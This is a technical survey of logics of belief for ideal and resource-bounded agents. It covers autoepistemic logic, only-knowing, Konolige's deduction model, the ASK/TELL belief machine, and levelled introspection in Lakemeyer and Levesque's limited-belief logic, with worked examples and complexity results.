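The bird example assumes that the agent has no other information about Tweety. "I believe that Tweety is a bird" does not express this assumption, since an agent that believes b may also believe ¬f. Moore's equation expresses it from outside the agent's language, by referring to every sentence that is not in T. *All I Know* (Levesque 1987) expresses it within the logic by adding an operator O, where Oα means "α is all I believe".

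Lα is true when α is true at every world in W. Oα is true when W contains every world where α is true and no others. An agent with more worlds in W has fewer beliefs, so including every world where α is true ensures that the agent has no information beyond α. For two atomic sentences p and q, Op implies ¬Lq because W must include a world where p is true and q is false, whereas Lp implies nothing about whether the agent believes q.

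*Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (Halpern and Lakemeyer, 2018) shows how to derive default conclusions from O using a second operator, N. Nα means α is true at every world outside W, and Oα is short for Lα ∧ N¬α. Let δ be the default ¬L¬f → f (leaving out the condition about being a bird), and suppose δ is all the agent believes.

1. From Oδ, both Lδ and N¬δ follow.
2. ¬δ is equivalent to ¬L¬f ∧ ¬f, so N¬δ implies N¬f. Tweety therefore cannot fly at any world outside W.
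3. There is a world where Tweety can fly, because f is consistent. By step 2 this world is in W, so the agent does not believe ¬f, which gives ¬L¬f.
4. By negative introspection, the agent believes ¬L¬f. It also believes δ, so it believes f.

Step 3 needs O. Without N¬δ, the world where Tweety flies might lie outside W, and the agent might already believe ¬f.

If the agent learns ¬f, then all it believes is δ ∧ ¬f, and L¬f follows from O(δ ∧ ¬f). The theorem Oδ → Lf still holds, but Oδ is no longer true of this agent. Thus new premises never remove a conclusion in Levesque's logic, even though the agents it describes can lose beliefs when they learn something new.

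Levesque also proved that the states in which α is all the agent believes correspond exactly to the stable expansions of α. O(Lp → p) is therefore true in two states, and O(¬Lp → p) in none. Lakemeyer and Levesque keep a version of O in their logic of limited effort.

### How well grounded must a belief be?

The patient whose only premise is Lp → p may believe that the treatment will help, with no support except that she believes it. Moore allows this because he requires only that the agent's beliefs be true if its premises are. Her belief meets this requirement because if the treatment helps those who believe in it, it will help her. But this gives her no reason to start believing it. Denecker and colleagues regard the second expansion, in which she believes p, as a defect if Lp means "p follows from my premises", because a rule that lets one infer p only after proving p should never yield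 anything new.

Konolige asked what the strictest reasonable standard would be, and his answer was to remove the positive reports from the agent's starting assumptions. On his version, T is the set of all φ that the agent can derive from

A ∪ {¬Lψ : ψ is objective and ψ ∉ T}.

The agent may still assume that it lacks certain beliefs, but it must derive φ before it can infer Lφ by a rule of inference. With the premise Lp → p, the patient would need Lp to derive p and p to derive Lp, so the only remaining expansion is the one in which she has no opinion about p. Konolige proved that every T of this kind is minimal, meaning that no stable set containing the premises has objective beliefs that are a proper subset of T's.

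Konolige also asked how much the agent should be able to infer about its own beliefs. If the premises contain no nested L's, propositional logic and the step from φ to Lφ are enough to produce a stable set. If the agent can also use all the axioms of KD45, the results are exactly those of Moore's expansions that are also minimal. Konolige recommends KD45 for an ideal agent, although he found that the extra axioms make a difference only with rather artificial premises.

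Konolige does not include the axiom Lφ → φ among the general principles. In his example, an agent believes that the office copier is broken, and also that the copier must be working if the agent does not believe that the repairman has arrived. It follows that the agent believes the repairman has arrived. But nothing implies that he has, so the agent has no acceptable set of beliefs. If one adds the premise "if I believe that the repairman has arrived, then he has", the agent can conclude that he has arrived. Konolige thinks such a premise can be useful as a claim about how reliable the agent is on one subject.

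Adding such a premise for every φ is dangerous in Moore's logic, because any belief can then support itself. Moore writes that an agent who assumes he is infallible "is liable to believe anything". Yet every stable set already contains all of these conditionals. They are harmless as conclusions, because the agent derives each one either from φ or from not believing φ, and so cannot use it to reach a new belief.

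### What a limited agent cannot do

Working out what an ideal agent would believe is computationally hard, even when the premises are propositional. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Niemelä found an upper bound on the difficulty, and Gottlob's 1992 work helped show that the bound is exact. Deciding whether a set of premises has an expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether some expansion contains a given sentence. Deciding whether every expansion contains it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

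These classes are one level above NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. If the premises contain n different sentences beginning with L, there are 2ⁿ ways to guess which of them are true. Checking even one guess is hard, because it requires working out what does and does not follow from the premises. Most computer scientists expect these problems to remain hard even with a fast method for every problem in NP. Requiring minimal expansions, as Konolige recommends, raises the difficulty by another level.

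Negative introspection requires far more computation than positive introspection. An agent that has derived p can add Lp at once. To add ¬Lp, an ideal agent has to establish that p does not follow from its beliefs, and a failed attempt to derive p does not establish that. It could look for a world where its other beliefs are true and p is false, but with 100 atomic sentences there are about 10³⁰ worlds. In first-order logic, which can also express "all" and "some", there is no general method for establishing that p does not follow. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of p if there is one, but otherwise it may never end.

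The agent also cannot first work out everything that follows from its premises and then add ¬Lp for each p it hasn't derived. Konolige points out that a rule for concluding ¬Lp would have to take account of every possible derivation, including those that use ¬Lp. For example, with the premise ¬Lp → p, the agent can derive p only after it adds ¬Lp. Moore and Konolige therefore both assume sentences of the form ¬Lφ and check them against the finished set of beliefs, which a limited agent never has.

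Suppose such an agent has the default about Tweety, and its other beliefs imply ¬f, but only through a chain of a thousand steps. It stops after a hundred steps without finding ¬f, adds ¬L¬f and concludes that Tweety can fly. If it later continues, it will reach ¬f and have to withdraw that conclusion, even though it has learned nothing new about Tweety. An ideal agent would withdraw it only if its premises changed. The limited agent could instead take ¬L¬f to mean "I have not derived ¬f in a hundred steps", which is true and easy to check. But then, as with the older brother, the default is reasonable only if a short search would find any evidence against its conclusion.

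## Belief as the output of a limited inference machine that can query itself

An ideal agent believes everything that follows from its premises, but a real program believes only what its own inference rules can reach. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, built a theory of belief on such programs. He represents an agent by a deduction structure, which consists of a base set of stored sentences and a set R of inference rules. The agent believes φ exactly when its rules can derive φ from the base set:

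belief set = {φ : base set ⊢ φ, using only the rules in R}.

The rules may be incomplete, meaning that they cannot derive some logical consequences of the base set. Suppose Zoe's base set contains her neighbour's two statements, p ∨ q ("there is a hen or a dog") and p → q ("if there is a hen, there is also a dog"). Her only rule is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. She cannot apply it to p → q because she does not have p, so she believes only the two statements, although q follows from them. If she also had a rule deriving ψ from φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ, she would believe q. Even then she would not be logically omniscient, since neither rule yields the logical truth q ∨ ¬q.

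In *Belief and Incompleteness*, an appendix to Moore's 1985 report, Konolige requires that the inference rules be computable and never lead from truths to a falsehood. Each rule must also have a limited number of premises, so adding sentences to the base set never blocks a conclusion. An observer who knows only some of an agent's beliefs can therefore work out others.

The belief set is closed under the agent's inference rules, so anything the rules derive from beliefs is also a belief. Konolige chose this mainly to keep the logic simple, but it makes programs that stop before deriving everything they could harder to represent. A modeller can build the stopping point into the rules if the program follows each line of inference to a fixed limit regardless of its other work, but the model is only approximate if all the lines share a single limit on resources.

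Konolige's main example of a built-in limit is chess. The rules of chess end every game after a finite number of moves, so they determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, and a logically omniscient player would know the answer. Konolige's player has inference rules that compute the value of a position from the values of the positions one move later, taking the highest on its own turn and the lowest on the opponent's. Each derived sentence records the depth of the search, and no inference rule applies beyond a depth N. The player can therefore solve endings of at most N moves, but not the opening position.

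### How the agent answers questions about itself

A deduction structure does not automatically have introspective beliefs. Konolige proves that neither positive nor negative introspection holds in his basic logic. In that logic, an agent's model of itself has the same status as its model of any other agent, so the self-model can be incomplete or wrong.

Konolige (1985), in *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, set out to describe how agents know their own beliefs and to give a practical way to build this ability into robots. In his theory, the part of the agent that answers questions about the world can also query a model of itself. To find out whether it believes p, the agent queries this self-model about p, and if the answer is yes, it concludes Bp.

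Positive introspection requires the self-model to return yes whenever the agent's rules derive p. Negative introspection requires it to return no whenever they do not, and requires the agent to conclude ¬Bp from that result. Negative introspection is harder to achieve, as it is for an ideal agent.

An agent has partial introspection if its self-model meets these requirements only for some sentences. Suppose an agent stores p and p → q and has modus ponens, but its self-model lacks that rule. The agent believes q, yet a query to the self-model about q returns no. If the agent treats this result as inconclusive, it only lacks a belief about its belief. If it concludes ¬Bq, it believes both q and that it does not believe q, which is the state G. E. Moore described. If the self-model instead had a rule that the agent lacks, the agent would credit itself with beliefs it does not have. Konolige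 obtains eight families of logics by varying the constraints on the self-model. When the rules are complete and there is only one agent, one family gives a logic with positive introspection alone, and another gives KD45 without axiom D.

Answering a query about belief takes only finitely many nested self-models, because each model receives a shorter query than the one before. To answer BBq, the agent queries its self-model about Bq, which requires querying a further model about q. Since q contains no B, the series stops there. A program can construct each model when a query requires it.

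A premise that mentions belief can still cause a loop. One example is the patient whose only premise is ¬Bp → p, "if I do not believe the treatment will help, it will". To derive p, a program with this premise checks whether it believes p, which means trying to derive p again. Limiting how many times the program may use the premise ends the loop, but the answer then depends on the limit. With one use, the inner query fails because no uses are left, so the program infers ¬Bp and then p. With two uses, the inner query has one use left and therefore derives p, so the program cannot infer ¬Bp and does not derive p. With three uses, the inner query has two left and fails, so the program derives p again.

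### The ASK/TELL machine

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, do not assume that an agent reasons by applying rules. Their belief machine has a set of states, an initial state S₀ and two computable functions:

- TELL(S, φ) is the state the machine enters if it receives the sentence φ while in state S.
- ASK(S, φ) is the machine's answer, yes or no, to the query φ in state S.

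An agent whose machine is in state S believes φ exactly when ASK(S, φ) = yes. The machine may store its information in any form, such as sentences or maps, and it may reject what it receives. But ASK must always return an answer in finite time.

The machine is meant to cover only what an agent can see without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime would claim they had always known, even if they had never considered the question. They would more likely say they had worked out the answer for 97. On this account, that reasoning happens outside the machine, which then receives the result through TELL and enters a new state.

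To support introspection, Kaplan and Schubert add a special constant, "me", which works like the pronoun "I", because a machine that only manipulates symbols cannot determine which names refer to itself. When the machine receives the query "I believe φ", it runs ASK on φ and returns the same answer. For "I do not believe φ", it returns the opposite answer. Both answers come from running ASK on φ, so there is no separate self-model that could differ from the machine itself.

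### Asking "do I believe q?"

Suppose Bolander's robot stores three sentences: "the dotted block is on the black one" (p), "if the dotted block is on the black one, the black one is covered" (p → m), and "if the black one is covered, it is stuck" (m → q). The robot must apply modus ponens twice to reach q, "the black block is stuck". Someone asks the robot whether it believes q.

In the deduction model, the robot passes q to its self-model. If the self-model is an exact copy, it derives m and then q, and the robot concludes Bq. In the ASK/TELL model, the query "I believe q" makes the machine run ASK on q. Suppose this machine also uses modus ponens, but only for a fixed number of steps. The possible results are as follows:

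| Model | What the robot can do | Does it believe q? | Answer to "do I believe q?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | It and its self-model have modus ponens | Yes | Yes |
| Deduction | Neither has modus ponens | No | No |
| Deduction | It has modus ponens, but its self-model does not | Yes | No |
| ASK/TELL | It may take two steps | Yes | Yes |
| ASK/TELL | It may take one step | No | No |

In the last row, the machine derives m and stops. Its answer about itself is correct, because in this model an agent believes only what ASK confirms. If the robot later works out q by other means and passes it to TELL, the answer changes to yes. In the deduction model, by contrast, a robot with modus ponens among its rules counts as believing q even if it stops after one step, so its report that it does not believe q would be wrong. The ASK/TELL model fits explicit belief better here, since the robot cannot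 yet use q.

Konolige suggested representing a limit on steps by giving every sentence a label D(k), where k is the number of steps it took to derive, and applying modus ponens only if the new label stays within the limit. Kaplan and Schubert object that such a rule is not sound unless the agent's sentences have a different meaning from the observer's, and that a sentence labelled with both 5 and 8 has no clear meaning. This objection does not apply to the chess player, because its sentences are explicitly about the results of searches of a certain depth.

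### Running one's own machine to find out what another believes

*Introspection and Reasoning about the Beliefs of other Agents* argues that building a system to reason about others' beliefs is largely a matter of building an introspective one, since an agent that can examine its own design can use it as a model of theirs. Kaplan and Schubert worked out when this is safe. They call the method simulative reasoning, and they assume that all agents have the same inference machine and differ only in what they have learned. If an observer knows that Zoe believes φ₁, …, φₙ, the observer TELLs these sentences to a fresh copy of their own machine and ASKs it about ψ. If it answers yes, the observer concludes that Zoe believes ψ too.

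They prove that the conclusion is always correct if the machine satisfies three constraints:

- **Closure:** TELLing the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- **Finite basis:** For every state, there is a finite list of sentences that brings a fresh machine to the same beliefs. The machine accepts each sentence in turn without giving up any earlier belief.
- **Commutativity:** If the machine can accept a list of sentences in this way, it can accept them in any order, and it ends with the same beliefs.

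The proof imagines what would happen if the observer had Zoe's full list.

1. By finite basis, some list χ would give a fresh machine exactly Zoe's beliefs.
2. Zoe believes φ₁, …, φₙ, so by closure, adding them after χ would change nothing.
3. By commutativity, the machine could receive φ₁, …, φₙ first and χ afterwards, and would still end with Zoe's beliefs.
4. In that order, adding χ removes no beliefs. Whatever the observer's machine believed after φ₁, …, φₙ alone, including ψ, is therefore among Zoe's beliefs.

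These constraints allow some sophisticated machines, including one that discards earlier information when new information contradicts it. But the robot limited to one step violates closure. It believes m, which it can derive in one step. If someone TELLs it m, it stores m as a premise and can then reach q. An observer who knows only that the robot believes m and m → q would simulate it, get a yes for q and wrongly conclude that the robot believes q. Kaplan and Schubert note that Andrew Haas had described a form of simulation that does not need closure, but it requires the observer to know also that the other agent has begun trying to decide the question.

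Negative introspection causes a different failure. Suppose the neighbour knows only that Zoe believes there is a hen. He TELLs a fresh machine "there is a hen" and ASKs whether there is a dog. The machine answers no, so by negative introspection it answers yes to "I do not believe there is a dog". He concludes that Zoe believes this too. But if someone has also told her there is a dog, she believes there is one and does not believe that she lacks this belief. The machine violates finite basis because in its initial state it believes that it does not believe there is a dog, and it must give up this belief when told there is one. Kaplan and Schubert show that a machine that satisfies the constraints can have positive introspection, but can have negative introspection only in trivial cases.

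Simulation can also fail because the other agent reasons less well than the observer. In a puzzle Konolige uses, three wise men each have a white spot on their forehead and can see only the other two spots. A king tells them that at least one spot is white. The first man says he does not know the colour of his own spot, and then the second says the same. The third can now reason that if his own spot were black, the second would have worked out from the first man's answer that his was white. This inference is safe only if the second man is clever enough to work that out. Konolige lets the third man's model of the second have weaker rules than the third man's own. If the model lacks a suitable rule, the third man can no longer conclude that his spot is white.

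### How far the two models differ

Each model can describe agents that the other cannot. A deduction structure can have an infinite base set or a belief set that no program could compute, though no real agent could have either. A belief machine can reject a sentence or drop an old one, whereas a deduction structure believes everything in its base set, even an outright contradiction. Kaplan and Schubert also construct a belief machine that no finite set of Konolige's rules can reproduce. It has finitely many beliefs exactly when a certain computation runs forever, so matching rules could be used to list all the computations that never stop, which is impossible. If infinitely many rules are allowed, however, every machine that satisfies closure and commutativity and accepts everything it receives has an equivalent set of rules.

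Kaplan and Schubert disagree with Konolige about negative introspection. A deduction rule starts from sentences that are present, so it cannot have the absence of a sentence as its premise. They conclude that agents with negative introspection cannot exist in the deduction model, and call Konolige's use of the axiom misleading. Autoepistemic logic avoids this problem with its fixed-point belief sets. Konolige had already acknowledged that ordinary deduction rules cannot directly represent reasoning about one's own beliefs. He proposed rules that take the whole deduction structure as input, and a self-query can work this way. Both sides therefore accept that one can build such an agent, but they differ over whether it still counts as a deduction structure.

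### Does belief depend on notation?

In both models, an agent's beliefs can depend on how its information is worded. Suppose Zoe can reason only by modus ponens and already believes that there is a hen. If the neighbour tells her "if there is a hen, there is a dog", she comes to believe that there is a dog. If he instead says "there is no hen or there is a dog", she does not draw that conclusion, although the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. One could object that her belief is about the yard, which is the same however he describes it.

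Konolige accepts the dependence and treats belief as a relation between an agent and a statement. The alternative, on which logically equivalent statements express the same belief, fails to describe someone who has an opinion about chess. Suppose John believes that White can force a win. The rules of chess make this either necessarily true or impossible. If it is necessarily true, believing it is no different from believing any trivial truth. If it is impossible, no world is compatible with John's beliefs, so he believes everything.

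Real reasoners also depend on the form in which they store information. Kaplan and Schubert argue that what is obvious to a believer depends partly on how it accesses its beliefs. For example, a person can know the full names of Lincoln's and Kennedy's assassins and still have to count the letters to tell whether the names are equally long.

This reply does not make every kind of dependence plausible. Kaplan and Schubert criticise theories on which someone could believe "there is a hen and a dog" without believing "there is a hen". But their own definition permits this, since it allows a belief machine that returns yes only for the exact sentences it has received. We can therefore use the models to predict what an agent believes only after specifying its rules or its ASK function. A programmer can read these from a robot's code, but for a person like Zoe we have to infer them from what she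 says and does.

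## Introspection at a fixed level of reasoning effort

In Kaplan and Schubert's model, a robot that may take one step of inference and a robot that may take two are different machines with different beliefs. But the same robot can have plenty of time for one question and almost none for the next, so a model that gives its beliefs for each amount of effort would be useful. The logic that Lakemeyer and Levesque published in 2026 does this with a series of operators, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. Bₖφ means that the agent believes φ at belief level k, a number that measures how much reasoning it may do first. The operators can be nested, so B₀¬B₁q means that the agent believes, before doing any reasoning, that it would not believe q at level 1.

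### From one kind of explicit belief to many

Levesque's 1984 logic has separate operators for implicit and explicit belief. It models explicit belief using situations in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent can then explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q, because the agent can allow for a situation where p is both true and false and q is only false. In that situation, p → q still counts as true because p is false.

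Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2004), in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, objected that this approach demands too little reasoning in some cases and too much in others. The agent need not take the easy step from p and p → q to q, but it must work out from eight sentences like "a has property P, or e has property Q, or c has property Q" whether anyone has both properties. Someone does, but finding this out means working through many combinations. Because the puzzle contains no negation, the extra truth values make no difference, and the answer counts as an explicit belief.

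Liu and his co-authors replaced the single operator with a series, one for each level. The level was the number of times the agent could split cases, that is, assume each part of a disjunction in turn and accept whatever follows from every one. Even at level 0, the agent could infer q from p and p → q. It believed the answer to the puzzle at level 8 but not at level 7. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) interprets a level as what an agent would believe if it put in a given amount of effort. Some other part of the agent has to decide how much effort to put into a question.

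The 2004 logic could not represent beliefs about beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque added them in 2013, in a way they have since abandoned. In *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds* (2020), they returned to possible worlds and to beliefs about the world only. They predicted that full introspection would not be hard to add in the propositional case, and the 2026 logic adds it.

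### Worlds with a third value

A world in this logic gives each atomic sentence the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or * (both). It supports an atomic sentence p if p has the value 1 or *, and it supports ¬p if p has the value 0 or *. It supports a disjunction if it supports at least one part, and a conjunction if it supports both. The agent's epistemic state, e, is a set of worlds, and the agent believes φ at level 0 if every world in e supports φ. If the knowledge base (KB) is all the agent believes, e contains exactly the worlds that support the KB.

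Fagin and Halpern asked what it could mean for a sentence to have two truth values, as in the 1984 logic. One can take * to mean that the agent has not yet brought together the sentences that rely on p and those that rely on ¬p. This interpretation doesn't require supposing that a yard could both contain and lack a hen.

Zoe's neighbour told her that there is a hen or a dog in the yard (p ∨ q), and that if there is a hen, there is also a dog (p → q, which is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q). Lakemeyer and Levesque use the same pair of formulas as their main example. If these are all Zoe believes, the nine possible worlds fall out as follows:

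| | Dog: 1 | Dog: * | Dog: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hen: 1** | In e | In e | Not in e |
| **Hen: \*** | In e | In e | In e, but goes in round 1 |
| **Hen: 0** | In e | In e | Not in e |

Six of the seven worlds in e support q. The seventh assigns * to the hen and 0 to the dog. It supports p ∨ q because it supports p, and ¬p ∨ q because it supports ¬p, but it does not support q. So Zoe does not believe at level 0 that there is a dog.

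### Eliminating worlds

Each higher level removes worlds that depend on the contradictory value *. A world rules out the atomic sentences to which it gives 0 and the negations of those to which it gives 1. It is removed if a single atomic sentence has the value * in every world in e that rules out at least these sentences.

Zoe's seventh world rules out q and nothing else, and it is the only world in e that does rule out q. It gives p the value *, so the test removes it. Given what the neighbour said, she can deny that there is a dog only by treating the hen as both there and not there. The six remaining worlds all support q, so Zoe believes q at level 1.

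Sᵏ(e) is the set of worlds that remain after k rounds, and Bₖφ is true if all of them support φ. No round removes a standard world, one that uses only the values 1 and 0. Anything the agent believes about the yard, at any level, is therefore true in every standard world where its KB is true, so it follows from the KB.

Some conclusions need more than one round. The robot that needed two steps of modus ponens to conclude that the black block is stuck (q) stored p, p → m and m → q. Three worlds in its epistemic state rule out q:

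| World | p | m | q | Goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | * | 0 | Round 1 |
| Second | * | 0 | 0 | Round 1 |
| Third | * | * | 0 | Round 2 |

The first world also rules out ¬p, and the second also rules out m. No other world in e rules out as much as either of them, and each contains a *, so round 1 removes both. The third world remains after that round because neither p nor m has the value * in all three worlds. In round 2, it is the only world left that rules out q, so it is removed too. The robot believes m at level 1 and q at level 2.

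### Why a round of elimination matches a round of resolution

Resolution is a rule of inference for clauses, which are disjunctions of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. If one clause contains p and another contains ¬p, the rule yields a new clause, called the resolvent, that contains everything else in both. For example, p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ q yield q. One round applies the rule to every suitable pair of clauses and keeps the old clauses.

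Lakemeyer and Levesque proved in 2020 that if e contains exactly the worlds that support some set of clauses, then S(e) contains exactly the worlds that support those clauses and all their resolvents from one round of resolution. For example, if the KB contains p ∨ b and ¬p ∨ d, where b and d stand for the rest of each clause, their resolvent is b ∨ d.

1. Let w be a world in e that does not support b ∨ d. Then w rules out every part of b and every part of d.
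2. Any world in e that rules out at least as much still has to support the two original clauses. It can do that only by supporting both p and ¬p, so it gives p the value *. The test therefore removes w.
3. Now let w be a world in e that supports every resolvent and gives p the value *. Change p to 1 if the KB has a clause p ∨ b where w does not support b, and to 0 otherwise.
4. The changed world still supports the KB. The only clauses at risk after a change to 1 have the form ¬p ∨ d, and w supports d because it supports b ∨ d but not b. After a change to 0, the only clauses at risk have the form p ∨ b, and w supports b in all of them.
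5. So e contains a world that rules out as much as w without giving p the value *. The same argument works for every atomic sentence, so w stays.

Repeated resolution eventually reaches every consequence of the KB, so the agent believes each consequence at some level. That level can be low even for a long derivation, because each round combines many pairs at once. After k rounds, a clause can draw on up to 2ᵏ sentences from the KB. If agent B must derive q from p through a chain of a thousand conditionals, it has 1,001 premises to combine, and it believes q at level 10 but not at level 9. Levels therefore measure the depth of a derivation rather than its length, unlike logics that count each step.

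### Beliefs about levels of belief

The meaning of Bⱼ inside Bₖ depends on whether j is greater than k. If it is not, the agent has done enough reasoning to reach Sʲ(e), and Bⱼα is true if every world in Sʲ(e) supports α. If j is greater than k, the agent has not done that reasoning and can be sure only that Sʲ(e) will be a subset of Sᵏ(e), because rounds only remove worlds. It believes Bⱼα if every world in every such subset supports α, and ¬Bⱼα if every such subset contains a world that does not support α.

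Lakemeyer and Levesque prove four main results from these rules. In the table, j is greater than k.

| Theorem | Formula | Zoe |
|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection | Bₖα → BₖBₖα | At level 1 she believes q, and believes that she believes it at level 1 |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bₖα → Bₖ¬Bₖα | At level 0 she does not believe q, and believes that she does not believe it at level 0 |
| Introspective cumulativity | Bₖα → BₖBⱼα | At level 0 she believes p ∨ q, and believes that she will still believe it at level 5 |
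| Silence about higher levels | ¬Bₖα → (¬BₖBⱼα ∧ ¬Bₖ¬Bⱼα) | At level 0 she has no view on whether she believes q at level 1 |

The two introspection theorems hold because whether all of Sᵏ(e) supports α does not vary from one world to another. They held in Zoe's original model for the same reason, since the arrows from every world led to the same pair of worlds. Cumulativity holds because a sentence supported throughout Sᵏ(e) is also supported throughout any part of it.

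The agent believes neither Bⱼα nor ¬Bⱼα. It cannot believe Bⱼα because one subset of Sᵏ(e) is Sᵏ(e) itself, which contains a world that does not support α. It cannot believe ¬Bⱼα because another subset is the empty set, which contains no such world.

Negative introspection takes much less reasoning here than for an ideal agent, which has to establish that a sentence does not follow from its beliefs at all. Zoe only has to finish k rounds and check the result. Her conclusion, "I do not believe q at level 0", remains true when she reasons further, and she still believes it at level 1.

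The rules give bad results once the agent uncovers a contradiction. If the KB is p ∧ ¬p, every world in e gives p the value *, and round 1 removes them all. The agent then believes every sentence at level 1, including that it does not believe p at level 1. Lakemeyer and Levesque allow for this case in their results on negative introspection, but they also state, without exception, that an agent at level k never believes that it will not believe α at a higher level, which is true only while some worlds remain.

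Zoe also fails to believe a sentence that seems to require no knowledge of the future. At level 0, she believes that there is a hen or there is not, but she does not believe B₁q ∨ ¬B₁q, "at level 1 I will believe q or I will not". Lakemeyer and Levesque find this perhaps the most surprising consequence of their rules, and suggest that the agent is completely oblivious to its beliefs at higher levels. It seems to be a side effect of the rule that a world must support one part of a disjunction to support the whole. A lack of effort does not really explain it, since Zoe could accept the sentence without thinking about the dog at all.

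A different problem arises with three operators. B₀B₁q is false, because at level 0 Zoe has no view about level 1. But B₁B₀B₁q is true, so at level 1 she wrongly believes that she had such a view at level 0. The rules evaluate the innermost operator from level 1, where Zoe has already reached q, although the sentence is about what she believed at level 0. Evaluating each operator from the level of the one directly around it would fix this example. Sentences with two operators, such as B₀¬B₀q, do not have this problem.

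### Computing the answer

To find out whether the agent believes a sentence at level k, a program can remove the belief operators from the sentence one at a time, starting with the innermost. It replaces each Bⱼφ as follows, where φ no longer contains any belief operators:

| Case | Replacement for Bⱼφ |
|---|---|
| j ≤ k, and the agent believes φ at level j | ⊤ (always true) |
| j ≤ k, and the agent does not believe φ at level j | ⊥ (always false) |
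| j > k, and the agent believes φ at level k | ⊤ |
| j > k, and the agent does not believe φ at level k | A new atomic sentence that occurs nowhere else |

The result is an objective sentence, which the program rewrites as a conjunction of clauses. The program also applies k rounds of resolution to the KB. The agent believes the query if each clause of the query either contains an atomic sentence and its negation, or contains all the parts of a clause that is in the KB or was derived in those rounds.

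To check whether Zoe believes (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬B₀q at level 0, the program replaces B₀q with ⊥ and gets (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬⊥, which she believes. To check ¬B₁q, it replaces B₁q with a new atomic sentence r. The KB contains nothing about r, so Zoe does not believe ¬r. For B₁q ∨ ¬B₁q, it uses a different atomic sentence for each occurrence and gets r ∨ ¬s, which she does not believe either. If it used r both times, it would get r ∨ ¬r, which she does believe.

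The order in which operators are replaced changes the answer for the sentence with three operators. The program starts with the innermost operator and works outwards, and it finds that Zoe believes B₀B₁q at level 1, as the rules require. The published proof replaces outer operators first and gets the opposite answer, which the corrected rule would also give.

Lakemeyer and Levesque's main computational result is that the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the KB. Three other quantities have to stay fixed:

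- **The level k.** A round compares every pair of clauses, so it can roughly square their number. For a KB of N short clauses, the bound is about N² after one round, N⁴ after two and N⁸ after three. Each level has its own polynomial, but no single polynomial covers all levels.
- **The length of each sentence in the KB.** Rewriting a long sentence as clauses can make it exponentially longer. The KB may still be huge, provided it consists of many short sentences.
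- **The length of the query.** The program has to rewrite the query as clauses too, and a longer query can contain more belief operators.

The assumption that a query is short is stronger than it looks. Without quantifiers, the question in the 2004 puzzle becomes "a has both properties, or b has both", and so on for seven individuals. Written as a conjunction of clauses, it has 2⁷ = 128 clauses, each containing all of one of the puzzle's eight sentences. An answer that was a belief at level 8 in 2004 is therefore a belief at level 0 in the 2026 logic. The work is now in rewriting the query, which the level doesn't measure and which would produce 2⁵⁰ clauses for fifty individuals. Levels from different logics are not comparable, and even within one logic they leave out part of the effort.

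Whether low levels are enough in practice depends on the problem. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, built a program called Limbo on the case-splitting version and tested it on Sudoku and Minesweeper, where a few splits were often enough. Existing programs for deciding whether a set of clauses is consistent are unlikely to help with the resolution version. If a KB's inconsistency first appears at level 17, the agent may come to believe an unrelated sentence at exactly that level. Such a program might detect the inconsistency quickly but, as Lakemeyer and Levesque observe, it would not identify the level.

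### The cost of assuming consistency

At level 0, Zoe cannot rule out coming to believe p ∧ ¬p at some higher level. This seems too cautious if somebody has assured her that her KB is consistent. Lakemeyer and Levesque therefore consider a variant in which every epistemic state must contain at least one standard world. The same requirement applies to the subsets the agent considers when it reasons about higher levels, so the empty set is no longer among them.

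The variant keeps both kinds of introspection and improves on the original in some ways. The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. If it believes α at level k, it also believes at that level that it will never believe ¬α.

But the agent now also has introspective beliefs that it could not reach without a great deal of reasoning. For objective sentences φ and ψ, Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that

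φ → ψ is valid exactly when Oφ → B₀¬B₁¬ψ is valid.

Suppose φ is all the agent believes, written Oφ. If φ implies ψ, the agent believes at level 0 that it will not believe ¬ψ at level 1, however long the proof is.

This holds because the agent believes ¬B₁¬ψ at level 0 if and only if every consistent subset of its worlds contains a world that does not support ¬ψ. The consistent subsets with just one world are those containing a single standard world, so ψ must be true in every standard world in e. These are exactly the ordinary worlds where φ is true, so φ implies ψ. Conversely, if φ implies ψ, every consistent subset contains a standard world where ψ is true, and that world does not support ¬ψ.

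In this variant, Zoe still does not believe at level 0 that there is a dog. But she believes at level 0 that she will not believe at level 1 that there is no dog, which only reasoning she has not yet done could justify. If her KB contained the axioms of a mathematical theory, she would have the same kind of belief about every theorem.

Deciding whether one propositional sentence implies another is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method is always fast. Deciding what the agent believes about its own beliefs is at least as hard, even at level 0. Keeping the query short does not help, because deciding whether a large KB of short sentences implies a single atomic sentence is already co-NP-complete. Lakemeyer and Levesque therefore keep the original rules, under which the agent may suspect that it will contradict itself in the future.

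The difficulty comes from giving the agent every introspective conclusion that consistency would justify. A model could instead require the agent to believe α before it concludes that it will never believe ¬α. The agent would then miss some correct conclusions about its future beliefs, but it would not have to solve the whole problem at level 0.

### Knowing in advance what one could work out

Lakemeyer and Levesque (2013), in *Decidable Reasoning in a Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection*, had treated higher levels very differently. In that logic, both of these principles are valid:

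- B₈α → B₀B₈α
- ¬B₈α → B₀¬B₈α

An agent therefore knows at level 0 whether it could solve a puzzle at level 8. In 2026, Lakemeyer and Levesque called this assumption "much too strong", because the agent could not find out without doing the extra work.

The old principles make sense as an observer's description, since a programmer can run the level-8 procedure on the robot's knowledge base. But if the robot itself had the result before doing any reasoning, the lower levels would hardly limit it. Its reasoning never derives a falsehood from truths, so if it trusted that reasoning and learned at level 0 that it would believe q at level 8, it could accept q at once.

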